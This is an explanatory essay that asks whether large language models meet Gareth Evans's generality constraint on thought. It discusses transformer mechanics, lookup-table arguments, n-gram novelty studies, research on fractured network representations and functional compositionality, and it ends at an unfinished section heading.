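# Recombining Words and Recombining Representations in Language Models

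## The generality constraint and how a language model produces text

The generality constraint is a condition on having a thought. The British philosopher Gareth Evans (1946–1980) set it out in *The Varieties of Reference*, a book about how people think and talk about particular things, which John McDowell edited for publication in 1982, after Evans's death. Roughly, anyone who can think that one thing has one property, and that another thing has another, must also be able to think of each thing as having the other's property. Some philosophers have used the constraint to test whether a creature has concepts at all. This test is hard to apply to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they easily write new combinations of familiar words, but this doesn't show whether anything inside them recombines in a matching way.

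### Evans's condition on thoughts

Grzankowski (2022), in *Generalized generality and non-propositional attitudes*, gives the example that someone who can think that Sally is tall and that Mary is short can also think that Sally is short and that Mary is tall. In the usual notation, *a* and *b* stand for the things thought about and *F* and *G* for the properties. Evans's formulation, in section 4.3 of the book, covers only a change of property. A subject who can think that *a* is *F* needs "the conceptual resources for entertaining the thought that *a* is *G*", for any property *G* of which the subject has some conception. But he clearly meant the object to vary too. As Clapp and Duhau point out in *Varieties of the generality constraint*, one of his footnotes places each thought at the intersection of two series. One series keeps the property and changes the object (*a* is *F*, *b* is *F*,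 *c* is *F*), while the other keeps the object and changes the property (*a* is *F*, *a* is *G*, *a* is *H*). A thinker who can think about ten objects and ten properties can therefore think a hundred such thoughts, though she will never actually think most of them.

Entertaining a thought does not require believing it. A thinker who knows that Sally is the tallest person in the room only needs to grasp what it would be for Sally to be short. An occasional failure to entertain a thought does not count against the thinker either. Grzankowski gives the examples of a blow to the head and a thought too traumatic to form. Evans himself allowed that the constraint might be "an ideal, to which our actual system of thoughts only approximately conforms".

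Philosophers also disagree about how much of the grid a thinker has to cover. "Caesar is prime" is grammatical, but it does not obviously express a thought, and Evans added a proviso that the predicate must suit the kind of thing the subject is. Grzankowski sees no reason to rule such combinations out. Clapp and Duhau argue that anyone who appeals to the constraint has to settle what counts as being able to think something, what counts as entertaining a thought, and which and how many substitutions the thinker must manage. They warn that the constraint becomes implausible even for ordinary people if all the answers are strict, and trivial if all are lax. The warning applies to language models too, because if printing a sentence is enough for entertaining a thought, a model passes at once and we learn nothing from the test.

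Evans would not have accepted that reading, because he kept thought and language apart. P. F. Strawson, who taught him at Oxford, had explained the structure of thoughts by the structure of the sentences that express them. As Lievers explains in *The Structure of Thoughts*, Evans reversed this and explained the structure of sentences by the structure of thoughts. He also held that a speaker can use a name to refer to someone without being able to think about that person. On the account of names that Saul Kripke made famous, a name refers to its bearer because of the history of its use, which the speaker inherits along with the word. Grush (2018), in *Understanding Evans*, gives the example of a woman who silently repeats a sentence from a language she does not understand. A name in that sentence may have a bearer, but it would be odd to credit her with a belief about that bearer just because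 she repeated the sentence. She can repeat it without having the thought it expresses, so we can't work out how many thoughts someone can have by counting the sentences they can produce.

### States that carry information without concepts

Besides describing human thought with the constraint, Evans wanted to use it to distinguish thinking, which draws on concepts, from perception, which he believed need not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003), a state has nonconceptual content if it can represent the world in some way even though the creature lacks the concepts needed to specify that content. The standard example is colour. People can tell apart two very similar shades of red when they see them side by side, even though most have a concept only of red and not of either shade.

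Evans's example about hearing introduces the constraint. A theorist describing how the brain locates a sound will say that the brain represents the speed of sound and the distance between the ears. Evans observed that saying this doesn't commit the theorist to thinking that the brain could represent the speed of light, or the distance between any other two things. One mechanism uses this information, and only to locate sounds. A person who has the concept of distance, by contrast, can apply it to the ears, to Oxford and London, or to the moon.

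Evans thought such information could be useful to the creature that has it. Bermúdez and Macpherson, in *Nonconceptual Content and the Nature of Perceptual Experience*, describe his account of hearing, on which an auditory state has spatial content for an animal once it is linked to behaviour in the right way, as when a rat swims towards the place a sound came from. He held that the state is a conscious experience only if it also feeds into a system that thinks, applies concepts and reasons. Bermúdez and Macpherson reject that extra requirement but agree with him that a creature can represent its surroundings without concepts.

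Philosophers still dispute whether the constraint marks the boundary between conceptual and nonconceptual content. Heck, in *Are There Different Kinds of Content?*, defends this division and adds the case of cognitive maps, the mental layouts that people use to find their way around. A person can believe that the museum is not by the harbour, but no map is simply the negation of her map of Boston. Beck (2011), in *The Generality Constraint and the Structure of Thought*, argues from experimental evidence that certain mental states fail to recombine and so have nonconceptual content. His best-known case is the approximate sense of size and amount that pigeons and many other animals have. *Counting-Ish Creatures and Conceptual Content* replies that such animals may lack numerical concepts but still have rougher, number-like ones that could satisfy the constraint. Duhau doubts that there is any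 plausible reading of the constraint that thought satisfies and perception does not, unless the result is trivial.

If Duhau is right, the constraint is a poor way of telling thought from perception in people. The example of the ears still holds, though, because it needs only one state carrying information that can be used in only one way. This matters for language models because finding that a model internally carries information about Sally would not, by itself, show that it can combine that information with any property it also carries information about.

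### From a prompt to the next word

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Suppose a user gives one the unfinished sentence "Sally is tall and Mary is". A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. It then replaces each token with its number in a fixed list, which often has a hundred thousand entries or more. This sentence would probably become six tokens, one per word, though an unusual name might take two or three.

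The model then looks up a vector for each token, which is a list of numbers, usually thousands long. At this stage the two occurrences of "is" have identical vectors, so they don't yet show which "is" belongs with Sally and which with Mary.

The differences arise in the layers, of which a large model has dozens. Each layer computes an update to the vector at every position and adds it on. If *x* is the vector at one position, a typical layer works in two steps:

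*h* = *x* + attention(*x* and the vectors at earlier positions)

new *x* = *h* + MLP(*h*)

(The formulas leave out the rescaling that most models apply to the vectors before each step.) Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. Each layer adds to it rather than replacing it, so a late layer can still use what an early layer put there, unless something in between has cancelled it.

Attention moves information from earlier positions to later ones, never the reverse. At the final "is", the model computes a query vector from the residual stream, and for that position and every earlier one it computes a key vector and a value vector. It multiplies the query with each key to get a score, converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, and sums the value vectors in those proportions. If the key at "Mary" matches the query well, the model adds information from that position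 to the vector at "is". Each layer runs many such operations in parallel, so another could fetch information from "tall". The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one large matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix.

After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final position with a stored vector for every token in its list. The result is one score per token. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

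*p*(token) = exp(score / *T*) / sum of exp(score / *T*) over all tokens

Here *T* is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can set. As an invented example, if the list held only three tokens, and "short" scored 4, "tall" 3 and "seven" −2, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 would be about 73%, 27% and 0.2%. At 0.5, the probability of "short" would rise to about 88%. The software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again for the next position, repeating these steps until the text is complete.

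These matrices and stored vectors consist of weights, and a large model has many billions of them. Developers set the weights by training the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. After each batch, they adjust the weights slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Further training then shapes the model into an assistant. In ordinary use, the weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, but the activations change. Activations are all the numbers the network computes while processing an input, including the residual stream.

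### Where recombination could take place

Suppose a model's training text included "Sally is tall" and "Mary is short" but never "Sally is short", and the model prints "Sally is short". One can look for recombination in the string, in the activations that led to it, or in the weights that produced those activations.

Surface recombination is the production of a new grammatical combination of words as text. Anyone who can read can check for it, and it is easy to produce. The exponential in the softmax formula is never zero, so every sequence of tokens, including "short Sally is", has some chance of appearing unless the software discards unlikely tokens before the draw. A good model makes grammatical sequences far more likely than the rest, but a large enough lookup table could return the same sentence.

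Representational recombination occurs when the same internal representations of *a* and of *F* combine in different ways in the model's activations, and each combination has the effects it should. Whatever represents Sally while the model processes "Sally is short" would also have to represent her in "Sally is tall", and whatever represents being short would have to appear again in "Mary is short". The activations must also encode who has which property, because "Sally is tall and Mary is short" and "Sally is short and Mary is tall" require the same four representations. Later computation must depend on this encoding. If the user then asks which of the two can reach the top shelf, the answer should change when the properties are swapped.

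The weights matter because Evans's condition concerns abilities. A person who can think that Sally is short keeps that ability while asleep or thinking about something else. A model's activations on a single prompt show at most one exercise of an ability, while its weights persist between prompts. Imagine two models that complete every sentence in their training text equally well. One stores a separate association for each sentence in its weights. The other uses a shared set of weights to join whatever name and property the sentence supplies. Their outputs on the training sentences would match, and the difference would show only with a pairing absent from the training text. A transformer could in principle work either way, or like the first model for some subjects and the second for others.

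There is already a case that language models have internal representations of some sort. *Representation in large language models* (2025) defends this claim against the writer Ted Chiang's comparison of these models to a blurry JPEG of all the text on the web. It argues that lossy compression is a plausible way for a model to form representations that then guide what it does. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) describes experiments in which models had to infer concepts from their definitions. The resulting representations settled into a pattern of relations that stayed much the same across contexts and resembled the human one. This evidence of organisation makes it more reasonable to look for one representation of shortness that is used in many sentences. But the paper uses "concept" to mean a hidden representation that the model uses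 in generating words, whereas Evans meant an ability that a thinker exercises in every thought about a given thing or property. A model could place "short" close to "tall" and far from "seven" and still handle "Sally is short" as a single memorised unit.

A language model can print "*a* is *G*", but does it do so by combining a representation of *a* with a representation of *G*? This question is narrower than whether the model has representations, and harder to answer than whether it can write a new sentence.

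## Why grammatical output does not show that a model meets the constraint

When a model writes "Sally is short" without that sentence in its training text, it is tempting to conclude that it has passed Evans's test. The argument against this conclusion is short:

1. The generality constraint is a condition on which thoughts a subject can have.
2. A system can produce every grammatical combination of some names and predicates without being able to have the thoughts that those sentences express.
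3. So producing all the combinations is not enough to show that a system meets the constraint.

Premise 1 does not depend on how strictly one reads Evans. *The Generality of Particular Thought* (2010) objects to two arguments for his strong version of the constraint and defends a weaker one, but both versions concern what a subject has the capacity to think. The conclusion allows that a model might meet the constraint and that its output might be some evidence that it does. That evidence is weaker the more easily a system without the relevant thoughts could produce the same output, and such a system could very easily produce sentences as short as "Sally is short".

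### A template program and a lookup table

Suppose someone types out a list of 1,000 names and a list of 1,000 adjectives, and runs this program:

```
for name in names:
    for predicate in predicates:
        print(name, "is", predicate)
```

The three-line program prints a million sentences (1,000 × 1,000) and fills every cell of Evans's grid, but nobody would say it has thoughts about Sally. It stores "Sally" once and uses it in a thousand sentences, so reusing a part is not enough to meet the constraint either. Nothing else the program does depends on whether it has just printed "short" or "tall", and it would run exactly the same way if someone replaced every name with random letters.

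The program is easy to criticize because it never has to answer anyone. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that does. He was arguing against a definition of intelligence, inspired by Alan Turing's test, as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. By intelligence he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

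Block imagines an hour-long typed conversation, in which people can type only finitely many strings of sentences. A large team of programmers lists all the strings in which one party's contributions are sensible, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the interrogator replies with C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. In another version, the programmers store a tree with a single reply under each possible remark, which avoids much duplication.

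This machine would say that Sally is short and, if asked, that she can't reach the top shelf. Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought up every clever reply in advance. He compares it to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Block would call Martians intelligent even if they processed information quite differently from us. He claims only that some ways of producing sensible answers are too simple to count as thinking, and he admits that he can't say exactly what more thinking requires.

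The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, disputes Block's verdict that the machine lacks intelligence. He imagines that cognitive scientists write a program that models a human mind, and that we credit it with thoughts. Automatic rules for transforming programs could then work out and store its replies to every possible hour of conversation. This would produce Block's table without programmers inventing Aunt Bertha's lines. McDermott argues that the table is just an optimised version of the original program, so we should grant it the same mental states. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, another reply to Block, agrees with him that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour shows this, rather than its inner processes.

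McDermott's argument makes Block's machine a less certain example, though it is hard to see why a table would contain a program's thinking just because all of that thinking was done in advance. Premise 2 still holds, because it needs only one system that prints the combinations without having the thoughts. The template program can serve as that system, since nobody has suggested that it is an optimised mind.

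### What a model "can" output

A language model is neither a template nor a table of conversations. But if "can output" means only that a sentence has some chance of appearing, the condition is even weaker than those examples suggest. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* that softmax never returns zero, so even ungrammatical strings pass. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a model "can" output all 10¹⁵ strings of three tokens, including "is is is", and all 10¹⁰⁰ strings of twenty.

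Even an untrained model can produce "Sally is short", because it uses the same formula as a trained model, but with random weights. If it spread its probability evenly, the sentence would have a probability of 10⁻¹⁵. Software that drew a billion three-token strings per second would take about twelve days on average to print it.

*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) explains that sampling from the full list of tokens often produces unnatural text, so truncation methods keep some tokens and set the probability of the rest to zero. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) treats truncation as undoing a kind of smoothing that spreads a little probability over words that don't belong in the context.

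Truncation makes "can output" stricter, but also dependent on a setting outside the network. A common method, top-*p*, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen threshold. In the earlier example, where "Sally is tall and Mary is" could continue with "short" (73%), "tall" (27%) or "seven" (0.2%), a threshold of 95% makes the software drop "seven", and the model can no longer complete the sentence with Mary's age. With a threshold of 99.9%, it can. The weights are the same in both cases, so it would be odd to say that the higher threshold gave the model a new thought.

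Relative probabilities tell us more. Hu and colleagues treat a string *s* as the result of a message *m* that someone wanted to express and of whether that person expressed it grammatically (*g* = 1) or made an error (*g* = 0):

*P*(*s*) = sum over all *m* and *g* of *P*(*s* | *m*, *g*) × *P*(*g* | *m*) × *P*(*m*)

A string can therefore be improbable because it contains an error or because people seldom have reason to say what it means. Their example uses the eight strings made from "The" or "A", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges", of which only three are grammatical. GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", because people mostly write about one moon. If rare messages lower the probability of grammatical strings in this way, no single cut-off can cleanly separate grammatical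 strings from ungrammatical ones.

Comparing minimal pairs avoids this problem, because both strings express roughly the same message and one contains a single error. Hu and colleagues tested their account on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. Within pairs, the difference in probability tended to follow the difference in how acceptable people found the two sentences. Unpaired grammatical and ungrammatical strings overlapped heavily in probability, as the account predicts.

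A model with random weights would not show this pattern, so minimal pairs are evidence that a trained model has learned something about grammar. They are poor evidence about whether it meets the constraint, because "Sally is short" and "Sally is tall" are equally grammatical and differ only in their message. The probability a model assigns to a message doesn't show whether it can represent that message either. If a prompt describes Sally as the tallest girl in her school, a good model will give "Sally is short" a very low probability, but it may still be able to represent Sally as short, just as a person can entertain a thought she doesn't believe. Comparing the model's predictions after "Sally is short" with its predictions after "Sally is tall" would be more informative, especially for combinations that were missing from its training data.

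### Competent use as having concepts

Some philosophers would object to treating the thought as something more than the competent use of words. Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Donald Davidson thought that a fully informed interpreter could work out everything there is to a speaker's beliefs and meanings. Inferentialists such as Robert Brandom say that to grasp the concept of being short is to know what would justify calling someone short and what follows from it. Block quotes Michael Dummett's similar view that a robot with the behaviour essential to a language speaker would deserve as much credit as a human for knowing what its words mean, however different its insides.

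None of these views implies that the template program has thoughts. It prints "Sally is short" and "Sally is tall" one after the other and draws no conclusion from either, and an interpreter has no way to work out what it believes. So a use theorist can accept that printing grammatical combinations is not enough for having thoughts. The disagreement starts with Block's machine, whose answers are as good as a person's.

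Dennett responded to an early version of Block's paper at a conference in 1978. He proposed that sensible responses show intelligence only if the system avoids an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step multiplies the time or memory it needs. Block replied that this conceded his point, because the condition concerns how the system works inside. He also found the condition ambiguous. Some version of Block's machine might meet it if a system only has to postpone the explosion until the test is over. But if the system has to avoid the explosion altogether, humans might fail too, because for all we know our own minds only postpone it.

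The use theorist's position implies a much harder test for a language model than producing grammatical sentences. A model that writes "Sally is short" should also predict that she will need a stool, deny that she is the tallest person in the room, and retract the claim when told that she is 1.9 metres tall. It should do the same for Mary, and for any other name and property that it handles. If it did all this, a use theorist would need no further evidence that it meets the constraint. Someone who reads the constraint as a claim about the causes of a thinker's abilities would still want to know what inside the model produced these responses.

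### Too many sentences to store

Another reply to the argument is that real systems have limited memory. A template can fill a small grid, but no system can store a whole language sentence by sentence, so a model that can produce any sentence must build it from shared parts.

Block considered the objection that his machine would have to store too many strings to be built. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. Block supposed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's conversation takes about 100. This gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, strings, far more than there are particles in the universe. He answered that the machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence.

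That answer doesn't work for real language models, which have to fit on real computers. Suppose a model has a trillion 16-bit weights, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Miller's 10³⁰ sentences outnumber those bits by about 6 × 10¹⁶ to one, so the model doesn't contain a list of them.

The numbers are much smaller for the simple thoughts that Evans discussed. With 100,000 names and 100,000 predicates, there are 10¹⁰ combinations of the form "*a* is *F*". Marking each one as true or false takes one bit, or 1.25 gigabytes in total, while the trillion weights occupy 2,000 gigabytes. A model could therefore, in principle, keep a separate record for each combination. Sharing becomes unavoidable with relations, as in "Sally admires Mary". With 100,000 names in each position and 10,000 verbs, there are 10¹⁴ combinations, and one bit for each would take 12,500 gigabytes, which is more than the weights can hold.

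So a model that handles long sentences must share something between them, but what it shares need not be a representation of Sally or of shortness. A program could sort 100,000 words into 100 classes and store the class of each word, how common the word is within its class, and how often each class follows each other class. That comes to 100,000 + 100,000 + 10,000 = 210,000 numbers, few enough for a cheap digital watch to store. The program can then assign a probability to any string of its words, including all 10¹⁰⁰ strings of twenty words. If it has put "Sally" and "Mary" in the same class, text containing "Mary is short" will lead it to produce "Sally is short" as well. But it treats the two names alike apart from how common they are, so nothing in it could count as thinking of Sally rather than Mary.

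Language models predict text far better than this, so they must share more than word classes, but we can't learn what else by counting sentences. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg, 2025) describes one possibility. It contrasts abstract rules with constructions, which are learned pairings of form and function. Many constructions combine fixed words with open slots, and what can fill a slot depends on the context and on similarity to earlier cases. A model could write new sentences by combining thousands of overlapping constructions. Unlike the word classes, these would carry meaning, but the model might have no single element that stood for shortness in every sentence about it.

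McDermott mentions a proposal by Dowe and Hajek that a program taking Turing's test should also be of reasonable size, so that it has to compress information about the world. This requirement would exclude Block's table. But Block had already suggested that programmers might find many tricks for saving memory without making the machine any smarter, and the word-class program is one such trick.

### New sentences and new proofs

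Models also produce text that is not in their training data, which rules out simple copying. Researchers usually measure this with *n*-grams, sequences of *n* consecutive words or tokens. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) found that, for small models, most sequences of five or more words were new. Shorter sequences were new less often than in human writing. For models trained on a collection of Wikipedia articles, 2% to 3% of word pairs were new, compared with 6% in articles written by people.

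Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, repeated the exercise with the Pythia models, an open family with up to 12 billion weights. They indexed all 334 billion tokens of the training text so they could look up sequences of any length. They had each model write 500 documents of 1,000 tokens, and compared these with Reddit posts and scientific papers from after the training text's cut-off date. About 93% of the largest model's ten-token sequences were new, meaning absent from the training text, compared with 98% in the human writing. For pairs of tokens, the figures were 8% for the model and 5% for the human writing. Much of what the model copied was boilerplate, such as a 64-token stretch of a software licence that appears about 45,000 times in the training text.

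These figures show that the models were mostly not reciting. They don't measure thinking, because a program that produces worse text can easily score higher. A program that picked tokens at random from a list of 100,000 could write any of 10⁵⁰ ten-token sequences, and the Pythia training text contains fewer than 10¹² of them, so almost everything it wrote would be new. Merrill and colleagues found a milder version of this in real models, where the larger ones, which predict text better, produced less novel text than the smaller ones. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 cut the share of new ten-token sequences from 93% to 71%.

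A new proof is much better evidence than a new sentence, because random choices hardly ever produce a proof. AI systems have proved statements that no mathematician had managed to prove, so these proofs were not in any training text. To write such a proof, a system has to use each symbol consistently from the line that introduces it to the end. If it has shown something about every prime number, it has to apply that result correctly to the particular prime that comes up later. The word-class program could not do this, and an inferentialist would regard this ability as the right kind of competence.

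How much credit the language model deserves depends on how the system found the proof. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and a model writes a valid step one time in ten. Its chance of getting all 20 right in one go is 1 in 10²⁰. If a program checks each step and lets the model retry after a mistake, the model needs about 200 attempts at individual steps on average. (This leaves out the harder problem of choosing steps that help complete the proof.) Even a proof written without such help would be evidence about mathematics only. A system might combine numbers freely with the properties of numbers and still fail Evans's condition by treating people and their heights as a collection of separate cases.

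### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that have the same output and whose internals can be inspected. Each network draws a single picture. It takes a pixel's position and distance from the centre, and returns a colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the whole picture, which therefore shows everything the network does. The researchers could also draw a picture of what any internal unit does across all the pixels.

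One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose the pictures they liked and the software randomly changed the small networks that drew them. Over many generations, this produced a network that draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote that network in standard layers without changing what it computes. They then trained a second network with the same layers, starting from new random weights, to reproduce the skull. They used gradient descent, the method of small corrections that developers also use to train language models. After 100,000 steps, the two skulls looked the same.

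The networks were very different inside. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in an early layer and persisted, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the units showed irregular patterns, and the two halves of the skull matched only at the output. The researchers then varied one weight at a time. Changing one weight in the evolved network opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made an eye wink, whereas changes to the trained network distorted the skull in meaningless ways. Networks that generated images of a butterfly and an apple gave similar results.

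Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate pieces do what one piece could do, and entangled because changing one thing disturbs others that should be independent of it. They call the opposite a unified factored representation. They also checked whether the trained network was well organised along directions that combine several units. Redrawing its activations along their main directions of variation made them look only slightly tidier, and varying the weights in random directions still ruined the skull. Networks with a more standard type of unit were fractured too.

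Unlike Block's imaginary machine, these networks exist, and no inspection of the two skull images would reveal how differently the networks work. This supports the general point behind premise 2, that a system's output does not determine its inner organisation. It is weak evidence about how language models are organised, because the networks are tiny, have no attention, and each learned a single picture, whereas a language model learns from an enormous variety of text. Kumar and colleagues accept that more varied training or a different architecture might produce more unified representations. The skull networks also contain nothing that corresponds to a name and a predicate.

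The paper's evidence about language models themselves is thin. GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials. When asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 all three times. This suggests that it had no single procedure for adding things up. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, but as the paper points out, it might have acquired either one general procedure or just enough separate ones to cover the cases that people try.

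Later work suggests that fractured organisation is not inevitable. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, trained similar picture networks and repeatedly removed units that behaved almost like another unit in the same layer. One network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343, and its remaining units showed much clearer symmetry. The effect was strongest at a particular number of layers, which varied by picture. To score a network, they changed each weight slightly and asked a vision-language model whether the picture was still, say, a skull. This score is rough, because a weight that hardly affects the picture would also pass. They left out transformers because it is still unclear what a well-organised transformer solution would look like.

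Two of the original authors, Lehman and Stanley, have since looked for practical consequences. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), they use the simple example of *y* = |*x*|, whose graph is a symmetrical V. In a network built by hand, one weight can set the slope of both arms. They trained such networks, and ordinary ones, towards a new slope and back, using only the right arm. The hand-built networks preserved the left arm much better, and Picbreeder networks had a similar advantage with pictures. The hand-built networks' advantage could disappear if the new slope was too far from the old one. So inner organisation can affect what a network does, but here the difference appeared only after further training.

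Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), again including Lehman and Stanley, come closest to studying language models in *Are UFOs Real?*. They train a second network to compress the first one's activations, and reward the first when its activations are easy to compress. This made the insides of picture networks more regular with almost no change in the pictures. They also trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96. With the extra reward, it needed about one-twelfth as many steps before it could solve problems outside its training set. The researcher Nick Cammarata recently argued that the insides of neural networks may be easier to understand than people thought, but they reply that describing a representation doesn't tell us whether it is a good one.

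The ordinary transformer, trained without the reward, shows how little correct answers can tell us about a model. It solved at least 99% of its training problems within 1,000 steps, but needed about 79,000 steps to do as well on problems it hadn't been trained on. For tens of thousands of steps in between, it solved nearly every training problem while still failing nearly all the new ones.

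## What the constraint requires inside a thinker

The small transformer that learned division modulo 97 solved nearly all its training problems long before it could solve new ones, so something inside it must have changed in between. What sort of change would bring a language model closer to meeting the generality constraint depends on what the constraint requires inside a thinker. Some philosophers believe that a thought must have parts, much as a sentence has words. Evans thought only that a thinker must have separate abilities and use them together, and he left open what those abilities consist of.

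### Abilities and parts

Heck distinguishes a weak form of the constraint, which only describes a pattern in the thoughts people can have, from a strong form, which also explains the pattern. The strong form requires the ability to think that *a* is *F* to consist of two abilities, one to think of *a* and one to think of a thing as *F*, that are distinct enough that having both explains why a person can have the thought. A creature could in principle show the pattern without the separate abilities, but Heck finds such a creature hard to believe in. Once it learned to think that *a* is *G*, it would immediately be able to think that *b* is *G* and that *c* is *G*, and nothing short of magic or divine arrangement would explain why.

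Evans accepted the strong form. In a passage that Grzankowski quotes, Evans described a thought as "a complex of the exercise of several distinct conceptual abilities", and he preferred this to saying that it has several elements. Someone who thinks on Monday that John is happy and on Tuesday that Harry is happy uses the same ability twice. Evans took this to mean that a single state of the person helps to explain both thoughts. He did not want to commit to the further idea that people think by manipulating symbols in their heads.

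Lievers reconstructs why Evans expected thoughts to divide in this way. To understand what it would be for Sally to be short, a thinker must know what it is for a person to be short and have what Evans called an Idea of Sally, which involves knowing what distinguishes Sally from every other object. For an ordinary physical object, that is its location at a given time. A thinker with both pieces of knowledge already understands what it would be for Sally to be short, even if the question has never come up.

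The philosopher Christopher Peacocke thought this argument relied on a doubtful theory of identity, and he offered another argument that doesn't. On his view, to have a concept is to know what it is for something to be the object or property the concept stands for. Suppose a thinker can think that Sally is short and also has a concept of Mary. The thinker knows what it takes to be Mary, what it takes to be short, and what it means to apply a property to an object, and so needs nothing more to understand what it would be for Mary to be short. Lievers objects that Peacocke never explains how people acquire this knowledge, which for ordinary objects must have a lot to do with perceiving them.

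Neither argument depends on what the thinker's brain contains, but Fodor and Pylyshyn made a claim about that in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They started from systematicity, which means that the ability to think one thing comes with the ability to think structurally related things. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Not every system that carries information is systematic. Martin Davies, a philosopher who developed several of Evans's ideas, gives the example of a creature that can detect a hawk diving on a beetle but not a beetle diving on a hawk.

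Fodor and Pylyshyn explained systematicity by proposing that people think in mental sentences, which follow the grammar of a "language of thought". The mental sentence for John loving Mary has one part for John, one for loving and one for Mary, and rearranging these parts gives the thought that Mary loves John. They counted something as a constituent only if it is physically present whenever the whole is, just as the word "John" is on the page whenever "John loves Mary" is.

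They were arguing against connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with networks of simple units, from which today's language models descend. Nothing about networks in general prevents one from having a unit for John loving Mary and no unit for Mary loving John. They concluded that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level of thought, though a network might implement a system of mental sentences, as a computer's circuits implement a word processor.

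Grzankowski doubts that mental sentences are enough to explain generality. A language of thought might have an awkward grammar that lets the symbol for Sally combine with the one for tall but not with the one for short. Ruling this out requires adding a general ability to combine symbols, and that ability then explains much of the generality. He makes a similar complaint about theories that locate the structure in contents (what thoughts represent) instead of in mental symbols. If believing something is just standing in a relation to a structured content, someone who stands in that relation to "*a* is *F*" and "*b* is *G*" may be unable to stand in it to "*b* is *F*". Once the theory includes the abilities to think of *a*, to think of something as *F* and to combine the two, Grzankowski sees no need for structured contents as well.

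Heck gives a reason to keep them. One could label every belief with an ordinal number (first, second, third and so on) without running out, and even define a relation that holds between two numbers whenever the beliefs they label differ only in their object. But that relation would look arbitrary among all the others one could define, and the labels wouldn't help explain why the constraint holds. It would be like measuring temperature with numbers whose order was unrelated to how hot things are.

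A network's activations for 100 sentences might likewise be 100 unrelated points, so that only a list could connect each point to its sentence. Or the points might form a regular pattern, in which replacing "Sally" with "Mary" in any of the sentences moves the point the same distance in the same direction. Such a pattern would at least suggest an explanation for any ability to recombine, even if no part of the network corresponded to a word.

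### Wholes that do not contain their parts

In 1990, the philosopher Tim van Gelder proposed a middle position between Evans and the language of thought. In *Compositionality*, he distinguishes two ways of making complex representations. Concatenative compositionality joins the parts so that they remain in the whole, as words do in a sentence. Functional compositionality requires only general and reliable procedures for making the whole from its parts and for getting the parts back, so the parts don't have to be present in the whole.

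A simple number code shows how this can work. Give Sally the number 1 and Mary the number 2, and give tall the number 1 and short the number 2. To encode a sentence, raise 2 to the power of the name's number, raise 3 to the power of the predicate's number, and multiply the results:

- Sally is tall: 2¹ × 3¹ = 6
- Sally is short: 2¹ × 3² = 18
- Mary is tall: 2² × 3¹ = 12
- Mary is short: 2² × 3² = 36

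The number 18 divides by 2 once, which stands for Sally, and by 3 twice, which stands for short, even though no part of the numeral stands for Sally. Multiplying by 2 turns any sentence about Sally into the matching sentence about Mary (6 becomes 12, and 18 becomes 36), so one can change a part without first factoring the number. The logician Kurt Gödel used a code of this type in the 1930s to turn statements of arithmetic into numbers.

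Defenders of the language of thought reply that a part has to be physically present to cause anything, so parts that exist only "functionally" can't explain what a thinker does. That doesn't seem to follow. A machine that handles these codes could test whether a number is divisible by 9 and print "needs a stool" whenever it is. Divisibility by 9 is a feature of the whole number, yet the machine would respond to it in every sentence about a short person. A feature can help explain what a thinker does if later steps depend on it, even if it has no separate location.

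A transformer may use both arrangements. When it processes "Sally is short", the vectors at "Sally" and "short" occupy separate positions, like words on a page. After attention moves information about both to a later position, one vector there may carry the whole combination, with no block of numbers reserved for Sally. Schemes for doing this predate transformers. For example, Paul Smolensky's tensor products multiply a vector for each thing by a vector for its role.

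Van Gelder uses the distinction to argue that a network can have compositional representations without implementing a language of thought. This removes one reason to doubt that networks could meet the constraint, but it doesn't establish which ones do. If a researcher can recover "Sally" and "short" from a network's activations, the information is there. The network might still react to each combination separately and never use what its sentences about Sally have in common.

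### A language of a hundred sentences

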